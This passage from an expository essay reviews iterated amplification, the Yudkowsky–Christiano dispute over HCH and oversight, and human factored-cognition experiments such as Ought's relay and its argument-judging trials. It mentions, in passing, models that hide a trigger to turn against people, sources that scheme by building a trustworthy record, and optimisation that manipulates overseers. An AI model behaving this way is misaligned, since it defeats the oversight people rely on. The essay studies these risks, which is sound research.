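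| Shortest path | How many steps is it from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |

These examples served only to train a second model, $H'$, to split questions and combine answers as the program did. $H'$ then replaced the program and produced the training data for $X$. The problems started small, with 8 lockers for instance, and grew to the full 64 as $X$ became more accurate.

$X$ learned all five problems. For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model on tens of millions of correct answers. $X$ needed modestly more training steps than that model and about twice as much computation per question, but it was given no correct answers. $X$ learned level by level, as the theory predicts. It learned chains of two or three slips first, since the program could handle them without any help from $X$, and longer chains once the shorter ones were reliable.

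These results are good evidence that the loop can work. It could easily have failed, because $X$ was learning from answers that were partly its own, and early mistakes could have spread. But the results are not evidence that people can split up hard problems, because the researchers chose problems with known decompositions and wrote those into the program. They say the experiments don't address whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. $X$ found its own shortcuts, but the researchers supplied the idea of halving the chain.

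Only part of the system had a narrow view, too. The program and $H'$ saw only the questions, the answers and a few looked-up facts, but every copy of $X$ saw the contents of all 64 lockers. The task would have been harder if each member had seen only a small part of the problem.

For real tasks, Christiano and colleagues relied on a comparison with human organisations, which often do much better than individuals. They thought copies of $X$ would be easier to coordinate than people, because they can work one after another, have no conflicting interests, and only need to be of some help. But people in an organisation have different skills and remember their work for years, so its success is weak evidence of what identical copies lasting 15 minutes can do. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called the work preliminary and said that later versions would probably include feedback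 from humans.

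## The Yudkowsky–Christiano dispute, 2018 to 2019

Yudkowsky was worried about problems that nobody knows how to split up, unlike the five in Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiments. In March 2018 he wrote a long critique of Christiano's plan, which he published with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. He warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. Christiano had an answer to most objections, but each answer seemed to Yudkowsky to make some other difficulty worse, and he couldn't find one version of the plan that met all the objections at once.

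Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something the plan could never do. Yudkowsky answered with the example of agents who know arithmetic in the morning and algebra by nightfall. He couldn't see them inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method based on calculus.

### The example

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, until its error is small. The error is like the height of a landscape, and the current parameters are a position on it. The usual method, gradient descent, measures the slope and takes a small step downhill. It does badly in long, narrow valleys. Take a landscape with only two parameters and the error

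$$f(x,y)=\tfrac12\left(x^2+100y^2\right),$$

which is lowest at (0, 0). At the point (10, 1) the slope is 10 in the $x$ direction and 100 in the $y$ direction. The steepest way down therefore points almost straight across the valley, though most of the distance lies along it. A step of one-hundredth of the slope takes $y$ to 0 but $x$ only from 10 to 9.9. Larger steps soon make things worse, because above two-hundredths $y$ overshoots by more each time. At one-hundredth, $x$ needs about 460 steps to get down to 0.1.

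Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. Here it is 1 in the $x$ direction and 100 in the $y$ direction. Dividing each slope by its curvature gives a step of 10 in $x$ and 1 in $y$, which reaches the lowest point at once. With more parameters, the curvatures form a table called the Hessian, with an entry for every pair of parameters. If $B$ is this table, $g$ the list of slopes and $p$ the step, the best step solves

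$$Bp=-g.$$

A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is far too many to work with. Hessian-free optimisation finds a good $p$ without writing the table down. There is a standard way of solving such equations that never looks at the entries of $B$ and needs only the product $Bv$ for one direction $v$ at a time. Two measurements of the slope are enough to estimate that product:

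$$Bv\approx\frac{g(\theta+\epsilon v)-g(\theta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\theta$ is the current position and $\epsilon$ a small number. In the valley, moving from (10, 1) to (10, 1.01) changes the slopes from (10, 100) to (10, 101). Dividing the change by 0.01 gives (0, 100), which is the curvature in the $y$ direction.

Yudkowsky called his example, Hessian-free optimisation, slightly obsolete because people had stopped using it. He chose it because it has no everyday metaphor. A second derivative is like acceleration, which anyone who has sat in a braking car has felt. He thought no such comparison could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. Even if one could, they would be very unlikely to come up with it.

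Christiano could recruit members who already know calculus, so the example makes most sense as a small version of a harder case. In that case, the collective needs an idea as far beyond today's experts as calculus is beyond someone who learned algebra that afternoon.

### Understanding it or running it blindly

Yudkowsky saw two ways the collective might succeed. One member might come to understand the idea, but Yudkowsky didn't think a day was long enough. Otherwise the members would have to carry out the steps of a program that did the thinking for them, each acting as "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine". He didn't deny that this could work, but the program would then be a powerful AI itself, and the members would have no idea what it was doing.

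There is at least one other possibility, which is that several members each understand a part. With a single parameter, a step $p$ changes the error by about $gp+\tfrac12bp^2$, where $b$ is the curvature. A member who knows algebra can rewrite this as

$$\tfrac12b\left(p+\frac gb\right)^2-\frac{g^2}{2b}$$

and see that, if $b$ is positive, the best step is $-g/b$. She doesn't need to know where $b$ came from. Another member can work out how to solve $Bp=-g$ using only products $Bv$, if a note lists the few algebraic rules that these products obey. Somebody else can show that the difference between two slopes gives $Bv$. Prony's adders, after all, worked with differences of differences all day.

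Each of these people can explain her own result and say what would change if its assumptions changed. None of them understands Hessian-free optimisation as a whole, but they aren't in the dog's position either. Some of the understanding is in the written definitions and lemmas (small proved results that later work can use), which let them rely on an idea without relearning how anyone arrived at it. So I don't think Yudkowsky's two cases cover everything, at least for checking and using an idea that already exists.

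Inventing the idea is harder to divide among the members, because somebody has to want $Bv$ before anybody knows it is useful. The inventive step was to notice that the equation can be solved from products alone and that slopes supply those products with little computation. A member could notice this if two short notes, one on each fact, reached her on the same day and used the same words for the same things. But a collective with 10,000 notes has about 50 million pairs. A big enough tree has enough members to check every pair, but each member would have to recognise a promising pair while knowing little about what the others need.

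The length of a day causes a separate problem. Ought describes members who work one after another, each receiving the problem, the number of turns left and the previous member's partial answer. For three turns this is

$$f(x)=H(x,0,H(x,1,H(x,2,\text{"init"}))),$$

where $x$ is the problem and "init" an empty starting note. It works as long as each member can read the old note and write a new one in the time she has. Suppose members work for 16 hours and every day's discoveries take a newcomer half an hour to learn. The member who wakes on day 33 spends her whole life reading. The collective can put this off by giving different notes to different members, and by replacing long explanations with lemmas that members take on trust. That won't help if some idea requires one person to have 17 hours of material in her head at once.

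Much of the disagreement about capability is over whether important ideas are like that. Students with good textbooks and teachers still need months to learn calculus, which supports Yudkowsky's view, but engineers use theorems every day whose proofs they have never read, which supports Christiano's. Neither observation is much evidence about how people find new ideas.

Yudkowsky had no such doubts about long-lived members. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things". But he understood that the real members might be less able than an average person, and he wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel.

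Yudkowsky also doubted that amplification would go on improving its own results. If a network plays Go slightly better the longer it runs, a second network could learn to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 rounds, then run for another 200, and so on. But if the first network would settle on a mediocre move however long it ran, this training would only produce the mediocre move sooner. Unlike AlphaZero, amplification relies only on its members' own judgment. Yudkowsky pointed out that this is how it is supposed to preserve their values, but it also means that the members must already be capable of becoming very smart given unlimited time. Christiano accepted this constraint, but thought that people, including those with little time, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

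Christiano mainly replied to the challenge by suggesting that they run the experiment. He couldn't test Hessian-free optimisation, because inventing an algorithm was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought his approach could manage tasks that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder.

### Good members and a bad whole

Even if the collective did invent the method, Yudkowsky's worry about its members' good intentions would remain, because he usually thinks of an agent's alignment as applying to the things the agent understands. For example, when Searle's room orders from a Chinese menu, the man inside can't express his own taste because he can't read the menu.

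Yudkowsky used this as a counterexample to the claim that any system made of aligned parts is aligned. Moral people could operate the elements of a Turing machine, and their morality would not affect what it computed. Letting them break the rules when their conscience told them to would hardly help, because someone given two lists of numbers to multiply has no reason to refuse, whether the result will help a hospital find tumours or a secret police force find dissidents.

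The counterexample refutes the claim that good members guarantee a good whole, but Christiano had never relied on that claim. It also gives no reason to expect a bad whole in any particular case. Christiano replied that unalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens" and that it results from specific optimisation pressures, meaning some process that searches for whatever scores highest on a measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimisation, and repeat.

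The tram question shows the difference. The root can ask one member for the building costs and another for the running costs, and add up the answers. She can also ask 10,000 members to write a full report each, and adopt the one that convinces her most. Even if all 10,000 are honest, some will have made mistakes that happen to make their case look stronger, and she selects for those mistakes by picking the most convincing report.

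Yudkowsky described a more extreme case, in which the collective is so large that it carries out a clever evolutionary search for outputs its own members approve of. He expected this search to find ways of manipulating them, since people who live for a day and have an IQ of 90 "are not secure systems". Christiano agreed that aligned members can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that this would put everyone "back to square one". His plan works only if capability can grow without such optimisation. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and hoped they could find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and test them.

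The safety of the plan therefore depends on the earlier question about invention. Christiano's method could work if members can reach hard ideas through steps whose purpose they can judge. If they can reach those ideas only by trying millions of things and keeping whatever scores best, the collective may still succeed, but only by using the kind of search he wanted to avoid.

Christiano was paying people to find problems of this kind. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018) he awarded $5,000 to Wei Dai for points about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is, roughly, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. Small pieces might be a problem because a member asked to shorten a letter can't tell that the letter is meant to talk somebody out of switching a system off. Christiano also awarded $3,000 to Eric Langlois for arguing that making a collective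 more resistant to attack than its members may be harder than it looks.

### Imitating people and overseeing the imitations

Yudkowsky was most interested in the plan's idea of imitating people exactly. Ordinary training can reward a program for solving a Rubik's Cube, but it's much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of a trustworthy person would have that person's properties and no hidden extra behavior.

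He thought, however, that imitating a person exactly is harder for a machine than outperforming them. It's harder to imitate the play of the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku well enough to fool a scholar than it is to beat him. An AI that could imitate people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, and somebody would have to make it safe before using it. An imitation that is only good enough to fool a person can contain anything that a person wouldn't notice.

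Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't counting on it. The imitations would make plenty of mistakes, and the goal was to make sure that being stupid didn't make them malign. He planned to use *informed oversight*, in which a smarter overseer, probably an amplified system, has access to the inner workings of the model in training. He also needed methods for finding in advance the situations in which a model would behave badly. If somebody convinced him that either the oversight or these methods were impossible, he wrote, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

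Yudkowsky remembered an earlier version that trained a million predictors and compared them with one another, and he objected that nobody could compete with a millionfold overhead. Christiano had also become pessimistic about that version, and he thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost certainly too much.

### Knowing whatever the machine knows

An overseer can be smarter than a model and still miss something the model knows. Rohin Shah, who summarised Christiano's next posts in the Alignment Newsletter (2020), gives the example of a model that is supposed to write original fiction but copies from an existing book. The overseer can't search every book, but it would catch the plagiarism if it knew everything the model knew. Christiano called this property of an overseer *universality*.

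In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano asks whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand". His question is close to Yudkowsky's challenge, but he asks it about large enough teams. A single member may understand very little, as long as the team's answers take the reasoning into account.

To make this precise, he compares a question-answering system $A$, such as HCH, with some computation $C$, such as a trained network. An observer can learn what $A$ believes by asking it, but $C$ may not answer questions, or may lie, so the observer has to attribute beliefs to it by other means, for example by inferring from a chess program's moves how much it values a pawn. $A$'s beliefs have to be better than those that any reasonable method would attribute to $C$. A method is unreasonable if it supplies the knowledge itself instead of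 finding it in $C$. For example, a program that says yes to every question will say yes when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but nobody should credit it with knowing that the theorem is true.

It would be too strict to require that $A$ be more accurate about everything. A true fact can push some estimates the wrong way, as when you hear that it rained overnight and wrongly conclude that the picnic is off. Christiano instead takes the standpoint of an observer with expectations $E$. If $E_A$ and $E_C$ are the expectations of $A$ and $C$, then $A$ *epistemically dominates* $C$ when

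$$E[X\mid\Phi(E_A,E_C)]=E\big[E_A[X]\mid\Phi(E_A,E_C)\big]$$

for every bounded quantity $X$ and every suitably simple fact $\Phi$ about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose the observer hears that $A$ expects a bridge to last 40 years and $C$ expects 10. She should then expect 40, because she trusts $A$ to have allowed for any good reasons behind $C$'s estimate. Since there is always a more sophisticated $C$, Christiano lets $A$ grow with it, and hopes that $A$ need be only slightly more powerful.

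The case for informed oversight is short if the overseer is universal. The overseer scores each action by how good it expects the results to be, and the model learns to choose the action that scores highest. If the model chooses one action over another, the overseer must think that action is better. We should then think it is better too, because we trust the overseer's beliefs over the model's and our own. This argument covers only situations like those in training. Shah mentions a model that behaves well until it sees that somebody has factored a certain enormous number. During training, the model may not "know" in any useful sense that it will later turn against people, in which case the overseer has nothing to find out.

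Christiano worked through some cases but didn't claim to have shown that HCH is universal. If a program predicts well by reasoning from axioms such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying", HCH can repeat the reasoning on past data, see that the predictions came true, and start using the axioms itself. If a program simulates a room atom by atom, HCH also has to work out which atoms are Alice and what her mood is. He worried most about computations that work but are opaque.

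Limiting what each member sees may also stop the collective from being universal. Christiano expected people who receive arbitrarily complex inputs to behave badly, so he wanted to restrict each member to inputs small enough to handle sensibly. But people can apply some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once, and a restricted collective loses that knowledge. He thought the problem was probably manageable, though he called it subtle.

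### Harmful plans inside the tree

Universality deals with a dangerous model that HCH is overseeing, but HCH could also contain something dangerous. Christiano considered trees of as many as $10^{100}$ people, and ideas can compete and spread in a crowd of that size. If one member in a billion wrote an answer that persuaded most readers to repeat it word for word, those readers would pass it up in their answers and down in their subquestions, and more persuasive versions would spread further. According to Shah's summary, this selection should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. It could produce something that pursues goals no member has. This is what Christiano meant by consequentialism within HCH, where a consequentialist is anything that picks its actions for their effects.

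He proposed that HCH check its own work. In *filtered HCH*, each member still answers with the help of subquestions, but a filter examines the record of the work before the answer goes up the tree. The filter uses filtered HCH to find the best argument that something is wrong with the record, and then to judge whether that argument succeeds. It does this three times. If the record fails, a blank symbol goes up instead.

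Suppose a piece of work turns malicious with probability $\varepsilon$, and checking it takes $k$ times as much work. Each check then has a probability of about $k\varepsilon$ of turning malicious itself. The filter fails if at least two of the three checks do, which has a probability of roughly

$$3(k\varepsilon)^2.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and $k$ is 100, that is 3 in 100 million, about 33 times better than with no filter. When $k$ is 1,000, it is 3 in a million, which is worse than with no filter.

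The sum also assumes that failures are independent. An argument that fools nearly everyone who reads it will fool all three checks. Christiano hoped that a harmful plan running on top of well-meaning members would "know" why it would work, so that a universal HCH would know too and could block it. Shah wrote that he didn't understand this part well and would have liked a concrete example of such a plan. Without one, it's hard to say how likely such plans are or whether the filter would catch them.

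### Could HCH match Ramanujan?

Alex Zhu tested universality on a human example in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019). The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, mostly identities and equations, and often couldn't explain how he had found them except by crediting a goddess. Zhu imagined an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did. Mathematicians have since proved nearly all of Ramanujan's results, so explicit verbal reasoning can check them. But Zhu saw no reason to think that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them, as he understood universality to require.

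One of his examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to $n$, where $n$ is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house $x$ have the same sum as those to its right. Ramanujan gave a single continued fraction that covered every such street, and said he had known the answer would take that form the minute he heard the problem.

A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought this much less mysterious than it sounds. The condition on the house numbers is $x^2=n(n+1)/2$, which rearranges to

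$$(2n+1)^2-2(2x)^2=1.$$

This is Pell's equation, and the standard way to solve it uses the continued fraction for $\sqrt2$. The fractions 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408 come from it, and each gives a solution to the puzzle. For 577/408, $2n+1=577$ and $2x=408$, so $n=288$ and $x=204$. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could get from the puzzle to Pell's equation in a minute and from there to continued fractions immediately. The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved every theorem in Ramanujan's early notebooks and believes Ramanujan worked out each step.

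If this is right, Ramanujan was no stranger than other great mathematicians. But it doesn't help Yudkowsky's one-day members much, because the commenter attributed the speed to hundreds or thousands of hours spent in one area of mathematics. Members who start out as trained mathematicians are better off, as long as somebody has already spent those hours in the problem's area.

Another commenter asked how much computation this would take. Christiano had assumed that HCH with a budget of $kN$ could dominate anything that HCH could simulate with a budget of $N$, for some small $k$. The commenter thought HCH might have to take the theorem-prover apart and develop new theory to explain why it worked, and that the computation required could grow much faster than $N$. If it grows with the square of $N$, a million-hour computation takes a trillion hours to understand. The filter could instead reject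 whatever HCH can't understand within $kN$, but it would then reject Ramanujan along with the dangerous cases. The commenter who raised this option didn't think Christiano was proposing it.

A later reply on the forum relaxed the requirement. A universal reasoner may use an intuition simply "because it works". If Ramanujan's claims keep turning out true, HCH can trust the next one without sharing his insight. But a good record isn't enough for claims that nobody can check, because the source might be truthful only when somebody can check. A scheming source would build up a good record on purpose. To rule out scheming, HCH has to know something about how the source works inside, which a record of correct theorems doesn't show.

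### What experiments could settle

By August 2019 the two sides had not moved much closer on amplification. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano said that his critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would still ask why an amplified agent should be aligned, and that they thought he had only moved the core difficulty without solving it. He accepted that there was something to establish but disagreed with them about what the core difficulty was, and he thought a few failed attempts were weak evidence that a problem was hard. No experiment could directly settle that part of the dispute. Both sides rejected the claim that good members guarantee a good whole, so they didn't need an experiment to settle it.

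Several of their other disagreements were empirical, or had a large empirical part.

| Question | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Can short-lived members find an idea that none of them has time to learn? | Results on tasks that need such an idea, from members who start without it |
| Can a collective become more capable without harmful optimisation? | Whether the answers it selects exploit its members' mistakes |
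| Do imperfect imitations of people stay well-meaning? | How the imitations behave in situations unlike their training |
| Can an overseer learn what a model knows at a small extra cost? | How the cost of finding hidden knowledge grows with the size of the model |

Christiano told AI Impacts that he expected to learn from more powerful systems whether models pick up knowledge that simple overseers lack and then exploit it. The question about short-lived agents could be tested without such systems, by using people in place of the agents. The difficulty was finding a suitable task. Volunteers can't set aside what they already know, such as calculus, so the task has to depend on an idea that is new to all of them and takes longer than their shift to learn, and it has to have an answer that somebody else can check.

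## Experiments with people who saw only a piece, 2016 to 2022

Two years before Yudkowsky published his critique, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the engineering company Bosch paid strangers on the internet to write articles that none of them had planned. The job required no ideas that the workers didn't already have, so it was much easier than inventing an optimisation method. But the researchers were testing whether separate people can produce a coherent whole when none of them oversees it, and Christiano's tree also depends on this being possible.

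### Articles without an editor

Large online collaborations tend to rely on a few people who know how the parts fit together. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Nathan Hahn and colleagues, describes these people as a bottleneck, even in a project as open as Wikipedia. Hahn's team replaced them with a program that handed out small jobs, so each worker saw only part of the material. Some workers picked useful passages from web pages, others sorted passages into topics, and others wrote up a topic or edited what someone else had written.

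Sorting is hard to divide among workers, because someone who has read only 10 of 300 passages about blocked drains can't tell whether chemical cleaners deserve a short paragraph or half the article. To address this, the team built a companion system called Alloy, which combines people's judgments with a clustering algorithm (Schaffhauser, 2016, *Research Project Mixes Humans and Machines for Better Crowdsourcing*).

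The workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Their articles addressed 11 questions, including how to unclog a bathroom drain, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2016). Other people hired on Mechanical Turk compared the articles with pages from the top five Google results. They rated the workers' articles higher on all but two questions, both about travel, Schaffhauser reported.

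People who like an article about drains don't necessarily know whether its advice works. The comparison also doesn't include a single worker given the same total pay and the same question, which would have been the most informative test. And the researchers had decided beforehand that the workers would find passages, sort them, write them up and edit the result. The workers did more than Prony's adders, because they supplied the topics as well as the text, but they never had to work out how to split the job.

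### Programming in ten-minute turns

The members of Christiano's tree do have to work that out. Ought studied whether they can in a research programme called factored cognition, which it describes as solving difficult problems with small, mostly context-free contributions from agents "who don't know the big picture". Its researchers wanted tasks that would take one person far longer than a member's lifespan, and strategies a group could use to do them.

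They began with a relay that ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. The first player received only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this took over both. The relay ended when somebody computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

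One of the easier puzzles on the site asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are far too many to list. But let $w(n,k)$ be the number of ways to write $n$ using no number larger than $k$. Each such sum either contains no $k$ at all, or contains at least one $k$ that you can take away, so

$$w(n,k)=w(n,k-1)+w(n-k,k).$$

A player who found this rule could leave it in the notes along with the starting values, $w(0,k)=1$ and $w(n,0)=0$ for positive $n$. The next player could then write a short program to compute $w(100,99)$ without knowing why the rule holds. The answer is 190,569,291. Most of the insight fits on one line, but a player has to find it within ten minutes or leave partial work that helps a later player do so.

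The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours over 288 turns, about seven turns per problem. Ought's researchers estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player could finish 32 problems in 48 hours.

That comparison makes the relay look worse than the evidence warrants. Fifteen of the 40 chains had five people or fewer, so many problems got less than an hour of work before the volunteers moved on. The solo figure was an estimate, since nobody gave a matched group of programmers the same problems to solve alone. The players were also new to this way of working. The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person at this kind of puzzle.

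The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. In a step number each digit differs from the next by one, and a pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9. The players' program kept a record of which digits had already appeared, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as missing. The program would therefore reject 9876543210, a valid pandigital step number, because its only 9 comes first. The bug was still there when the last player finished.

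Ten minutes was too short to find the wrong line, because a player had to understand the problem, the method and the code all at once, and reading about the first two used up most of the turn. Each new player could see everything earlier players had written, so the obstacle was the short turn rather than limited information.

Players made the most progress when the notes included a next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem. One volunteer recalled a problem about prime numbers where the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which he could do in ten minutes. On other problems he opened a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but not what to do next, and he sometimes spent his whole turn reading.

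Players began to deal with this themselves. They put labels in square brackets and struck out dead ends so that newcomers could see what to skip. On one problem, several people spent their turns tidying the document and writing out next steps. A reader of the results later suggested assigning one player in every few only to organise the notes. The project's leader wanted software that hid details until somebody asked for them. He also came to think that anyone splitting a problem should first decide what each part must return, because a person can then write a test for prime numbers without knowing what it is for.

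None of this helps much with a hidden bug, because someone has to know what is wrong before they can write a clear next step. Project Euler also tells players only whether an answer is right, so a nearly right answer gets the same response as a wild guess. On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts brought the answer to within a hundred-millionth of the correct value, but the problem still counted as unsolved.

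### A wheel that got faster

A chain of people who each take part only briefly does much better when every attempt gets a score. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave participants a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a movable weight on each, and participants tried to place the weights so that it reached the bottom as quickly as possible. Each person in a chain of five had five tries, and then the next person received the last two arrangements and their speeds.

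Two things affect the speed. A rolling wheel uses some of its energy to spin, and it uses less if the weights are close to the centre. For a balanced wheel that drops a height $h$ without slipping, the final speed $v$ satisfies

$$v^2=\frac{2gh}{1+I/(mr^2)},$$

where $g$ is the strength of gravity, $m$ is the wheel's mass, $r$ its rolling radius and $I$ its moment of inertia, a measure of how far the mass lies from the axle. Moving the weights inwards makes $I$ smaller and $v$ larger. But an unbalanced wheel can also get a better start, if a weight placed high on one side pulls it round as it falls. The best arrangement takes advantage of both effects, so a person who knows about only one of them will miss it.

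The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding did not improve. Derex and colleagues showed them pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, and the last people in the chains did no better than the first. They had a good result but couldn't foresee what would change it, so they lacked understanding in the sense used for the benefits clerks.

Selection explains how this is possible. Suppose someone inherits two arrangements, copies the faster one and shifts a weight. She keeps the change if the wheel speeds up and undoes it if the wheel slows down. She needs no theory to do this, because she can time the wheel, and her successor starts from the arrangement she kept. Natural selection shaped the harvester ants' rules in a similar way, but here a few people with five tries each were enough.

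In other chains, participants also wrote the next person a theory of how the wheel worked. This made no noticeable difference to how quickly the wheels improved. People tended to write simple theories about one of the two effects. Those who inherited such a theory tried arrangements that fitted it, which gave them less chance to discover the other effect.

This is a warning about the hand-off notes that one-day members leave, because a confident explanation that is half right can be worse than a bare record of what somebody tried and how well it worked. Christiano would also worry about this kind of progress, because the participants kept whatever scored best without knowing why it did. If the fastest arrangement had also been slowly bending the axle, nobody in the chain would have had a reason to notice.

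The experiment doesn't bear directly on Yudkowsky's example either. Participants had a few weights to move on the wheel and saw the result within seconds. A person trying to invent Hessian-free optimisation can't change one symbol at a time and see the idea get slightly better.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought's next experiments limited what people could see as well as the length of their task. Its program Mosaic showed each person one question from a tree of questions and hid the rest. In January 2020 Ought published results from an experiment in which participants only had to judge arguments, which may be easier than producing them. If people who see one step each can reliably tell good arguments from bad ones, they could check the work of an expert whose field none of them knows.

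The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An Ought employee, acting as the expert, read a whole review and made a claim about it, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using short quotations from the review. A second expert added other quotations to undermine the argument.

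At depth 0, judges saw the claim with no argument. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the argument had a middle layer of subclaims. Some judges saw the main claim and the subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim and its quotations. Nobody was supposed to see more than one step of the same argument, though the pool of participants was too small to guarantee that.

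At least four people judged each step. Ought combined their answers by comparing a chosen percentile with a threshold. For example, if four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, so the step fails a 50% threshold. An argument passed only if all its steps passed.

Ought analyzed only the 49 arguments with enough judgments on every step, although its counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51, the total it had collected. The researchers cared most about not accepting false claims, so after seeing the data they chose, for each depth, the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of the accepted claims true.

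| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Depth 0 was barely more accurate than rejecting every claim, which would have given an accuracy of 0.51. The judges at depths 1 and 2 learned something from the arguments. But the difference between those two depths is tiny, and Ought did not claim it was real. With about 50 arguments, chance can easily move the accuracy by seven percentage points. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text to read, up to 600 characters instead of 400.

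The results depended heavily on the choice of percentile and threshold. For depth 2, Ought gave three examples:

| Percentile | Threshold | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Using the 1st percentile in effect lets the most skeptical judge decide. This worked best because most judges were too trusting. Even for false claims the experts had made up, the average judgment on a step was usually above 50%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so a slightly different rule for combining their answers could reverse the verdict.

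Larger arguments would make this harder. If a sound step has a 90% chance of passing, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time, and one with 30 steps only 4%. Ought hoped to eventually use trees five levels deep on whole collections of books. That would require far more reliable judgments on single steps.

Some mistakes came from the narrow view. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations that called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". A reader who saw only those words might well think of teenagers. The rest of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. One of them, for instance, was a college graduate.

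In Ought's notation, $S$ is the claim, $q$ the quotation and $t$ the full text, and the trouble arises when

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6 \quad\text{but}\quad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

The second expert could answer with quotations of up to 200 characters, while a review might have 5,000. Often no short quotation was enough to rebut the claim. To bring a probability of 60% down to 10%, the rest of the text has to lower the odds by a factor of 13.5. If that evidence comes from three separate remarks of equal strength, each lowers the odds by a factor of about 2.4. A judge who sees only one of them will still put the claim at nearly 40%, and may accept it under a lenient rule, even if every quotation is genuine and she weighs it sensibly.

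True claims could fail for a similar reason. One review spent a paragraph describing the small cruelties that a film's heroine puts up with before she snaps. The paragraph as a whole suggested that the reviewer liked the film, but no single sentence in it did.

Other mistakes came from missing steps in the argument. The conclusion of one argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them established that he was excited about the politics, and he was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because she was allowed to answer only with quotations, and she couldn't use a quotation to show that a step was missing.

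Ought proposed letting the critic write explanations and dividing complex steps further. Both changes seem sensible, and the gap in the China argument is easy to describe in a sentence. Later experiments on debate encountered a harder problem, obfuscated arguments, in which no participant can find the faulty step. The scattered evidence about the activists is a separate problem, because somebody has to collect the remarks before anyone can judge them.

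We can also learn little about arguments in general from this experiment. The same person wrote each claim and the argument for it, and was told to choose claims that suited a tree of depth 2. The instructions to judges also changed slightly. Ought listed these flaws and called the analysis exploratory.

### Wentworth's case against decomposition

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that nobody should have needed such experiments. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, and thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly people split up intellectual work. He labelled his post a deliberately one-sided rant and said his considered views were milder. The post still drew detailed replies from people who took decomposition seriously.

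Wentworth had heard about the relay from a participant. In this account, players spent their turns catching up and repeated one another's work until somebody, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. The organisers' records support only part of this account. On a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on earlier players' work and got the right answer.

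Wentworth also gave the example of a shop owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, and whose lawyer doesn't know what she wants. He expected an owner who was also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them could together. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could program and those who had to explain what they wanted to programmers. He argued that people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution.

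The example is good because both people are competent and want the same contract. The owner doesn't mention that her main supplier is her brother-in-law because she doesn't know it matters legally, and the lawyer doesn't ask. The members of HCH, however, are copies of the same person, so they understand one another's notes more easily, but they have nobody to ask if none of them knows the law.

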